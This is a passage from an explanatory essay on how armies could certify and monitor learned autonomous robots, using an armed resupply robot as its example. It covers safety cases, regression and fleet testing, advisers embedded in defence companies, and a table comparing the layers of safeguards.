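The greater danger is that the people writing a safety case know what conclusion they are supposed to reach. An engineer whose company has already promised the robot to the army will look for evidence that supports that conclusion, and may stop looking once there is enough to fill the document. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. They had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

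Officials can reduce this risk by paying a separate team to argue that the robot is unsafe, and by requiring those who claim it is safe to state beforehand which results would make them give up the claim. Both are easier when the robot has a narrow job. If the main claim is that the robot is safe for any order a soldier might give, the list of smaller claims needed to support it cannot be complete, because each new kind of order brings its own hazards. A long document would make the missing claims harder to notice.

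### Testing every update and watching the fleet

The Directive already requires monitoring after fielding and some retesting after changes, so the argument is mostly about how to do both fast enough. In a regression test, engineers run a new version through tasks that the old version could do, to find out whether it still can do them. They can replay thousands of recorded scenes in an hour, run simulated deliveries overnight, and save field trials for the versions that pass.

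Testing on recorded scenes is cheap, but the camera always moves the way the old version moved it. If the new version decides to turn left instead, testers can see that decision, but they need a simulator or a real track to see where it would have led. The scenes also become a weaker test as developers tune the model to them, so testers have to keep adding new ones.

After an update passes, the army could send it to a few robots before the rest. Suppose the old version fails on 1% of deliveries, and five robots make 350 deliveries in a week with the new one. The army would expect three or four failures if the failure rate hadn't changed. It might stop the update at eight failures, since an unchanged rate would produce that many only about 3% of the time. If the new version fails on 5% of deliveries, the army would almost certainly stop it under this rule. If the failure rate has doubled to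 2%, the army would miss the change 60% of the time and would need several more weeks to be sure.

Monitoring works for deliveries because the platoon knows whether its water arrived. After a shooting, there may be nobody who can establish whether the dead man was a combatant. The robot's log would record him as one, since that is why it fired. Monitoring can therefore produce a reliable failure rate for deliveries but miss the errors that matter most in an armed robot, and it can find those errors only after somebody has died.

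Continuous testing also needs people, and the Pentagon's testing office has lost much of its staff. With monthly updates, testers would have to check twelve claims a year from every developer of a military robot.

### Advisers inside the company

Wood and Hamilton argued in September 2026 that US and other NATO forces should move part of the review into development by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies. Testing one version of a learned system can take longer than building the next. If the review begins only when a product is ready, they argue, the army falls behind, and the company has to redo everything it has since built on top of any defect that reviewers find.

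An adviser could catch some of these defects while they are still easy to correct. Suppose engineers are collecting pictures to train the armed resupply robot. A lawyer working with them might notice that none shows a soldier surrendering with a rifle on his back, and an infantry officer might point out that farmers in the region carry long tools over their shoulders. The engineers could add pictures of both in an afternoon. If reviewers found the same gaps two years later, the company might have to retrain the model and repeat the tests.

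The obvious objection is that the advisers might not be independent. They would give their input "at a company's discretion", so a firm could consult them on easy questions and not raise the hard ones. An adviser who works beside the engineers for two years may also come to share their hopes for the product. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) raises a related worry about companies' influence on international talks over military AI, though it does not concern weapons reviews.

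Wood and Hamilton's proposal can partly survive this objection, because the advisers would not approve anything. The state would still conduct the formal review, and *The state operates it is not a shield*, a commentary from the British barristers' chambers Pump Court Chambers, stresses that the legal duty to review weapons rests with states, not manufacturers. But a reviewer who learns that a government lawyer has been advising the company may examine the product less carefully. The army could guard against this by barring advisers from reviewing products they worked on and by giving reviewers a record of the advice the company rejected.

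Wood and Hamilton say their advisers would add no oversight, and they present this as an advantage. It makes the scheme easier for companies to accept, but it also means the scheme can only supplement the existing reviews. Officials would get better products to examine, and get them sooner, but would still face the same question about what the tests can prove.

### The resupply robot with every layer in place

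Suppose the army adopts all of these measures. The table sets out what each would contribute to the robot's possible uses.

| Use | Run-time limits | Narrow approval | Graded experience | Continuous testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry water along a marked track | Speed, boundary, load | Practical | Quick to build up | Strong, because failures are easy to count |
| Drag a branch off the track | Speed, arm force | Practical for common obstacles | Quick to build up | Fairly strong |
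| Hold a tarpaulin over a casualty | Speed, arm force | Difficult, because success depends on the wound and the wind | Slow, because the task is rare | Weak |
| Shoot down attacking drones | Firing sector, time, trigger lock | Practical on a range and in cleared airspace | Possible with target drones | Fairly strong |
| Shoot armed people on a road | Firing sector, time, trigger lock | Only where officers can keep civilians out | Possible only if a soldier approves each shot | Weak, because nobody may confirm who was hit |
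| Carry out an order nobody anticipated | The same physical limits | None | None | Only afterwards |

A safety case would connect the entries in each row and show the gaps between them. Advisers inside the company could improve the product in every row. For water deliveries, the layers support one another well. The monitor prevents the worst accidents, the approval limits the conditions, and the delivery record shows whether an update has done damage. An official could sign that approval with a clear idea of what might go wrong.

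For the road guard, the strongest layers control where and when the robot can fire, but the model still selects whom to shoot. The army could have a soldier approve each target, which would move the robot into the semi-autonomous category and require testers to examine the soldier's attention too. It would also take up the soldier's time, which the robot was supposed to save.

When a robot receives an order that nobody anticipated, the army can have it refuse, or let it try slowly and gently while a soldier stands by with a stop button. Trying is reasonable for the branch, since the most likely bad outcome is ten wasted minutes. It is harder to justify for the tarpaulin, because an arm can stay within every limit on speed and force while it lowers wet canvas over a wounded man's face, and only the soldier standing there would know to lift it off.
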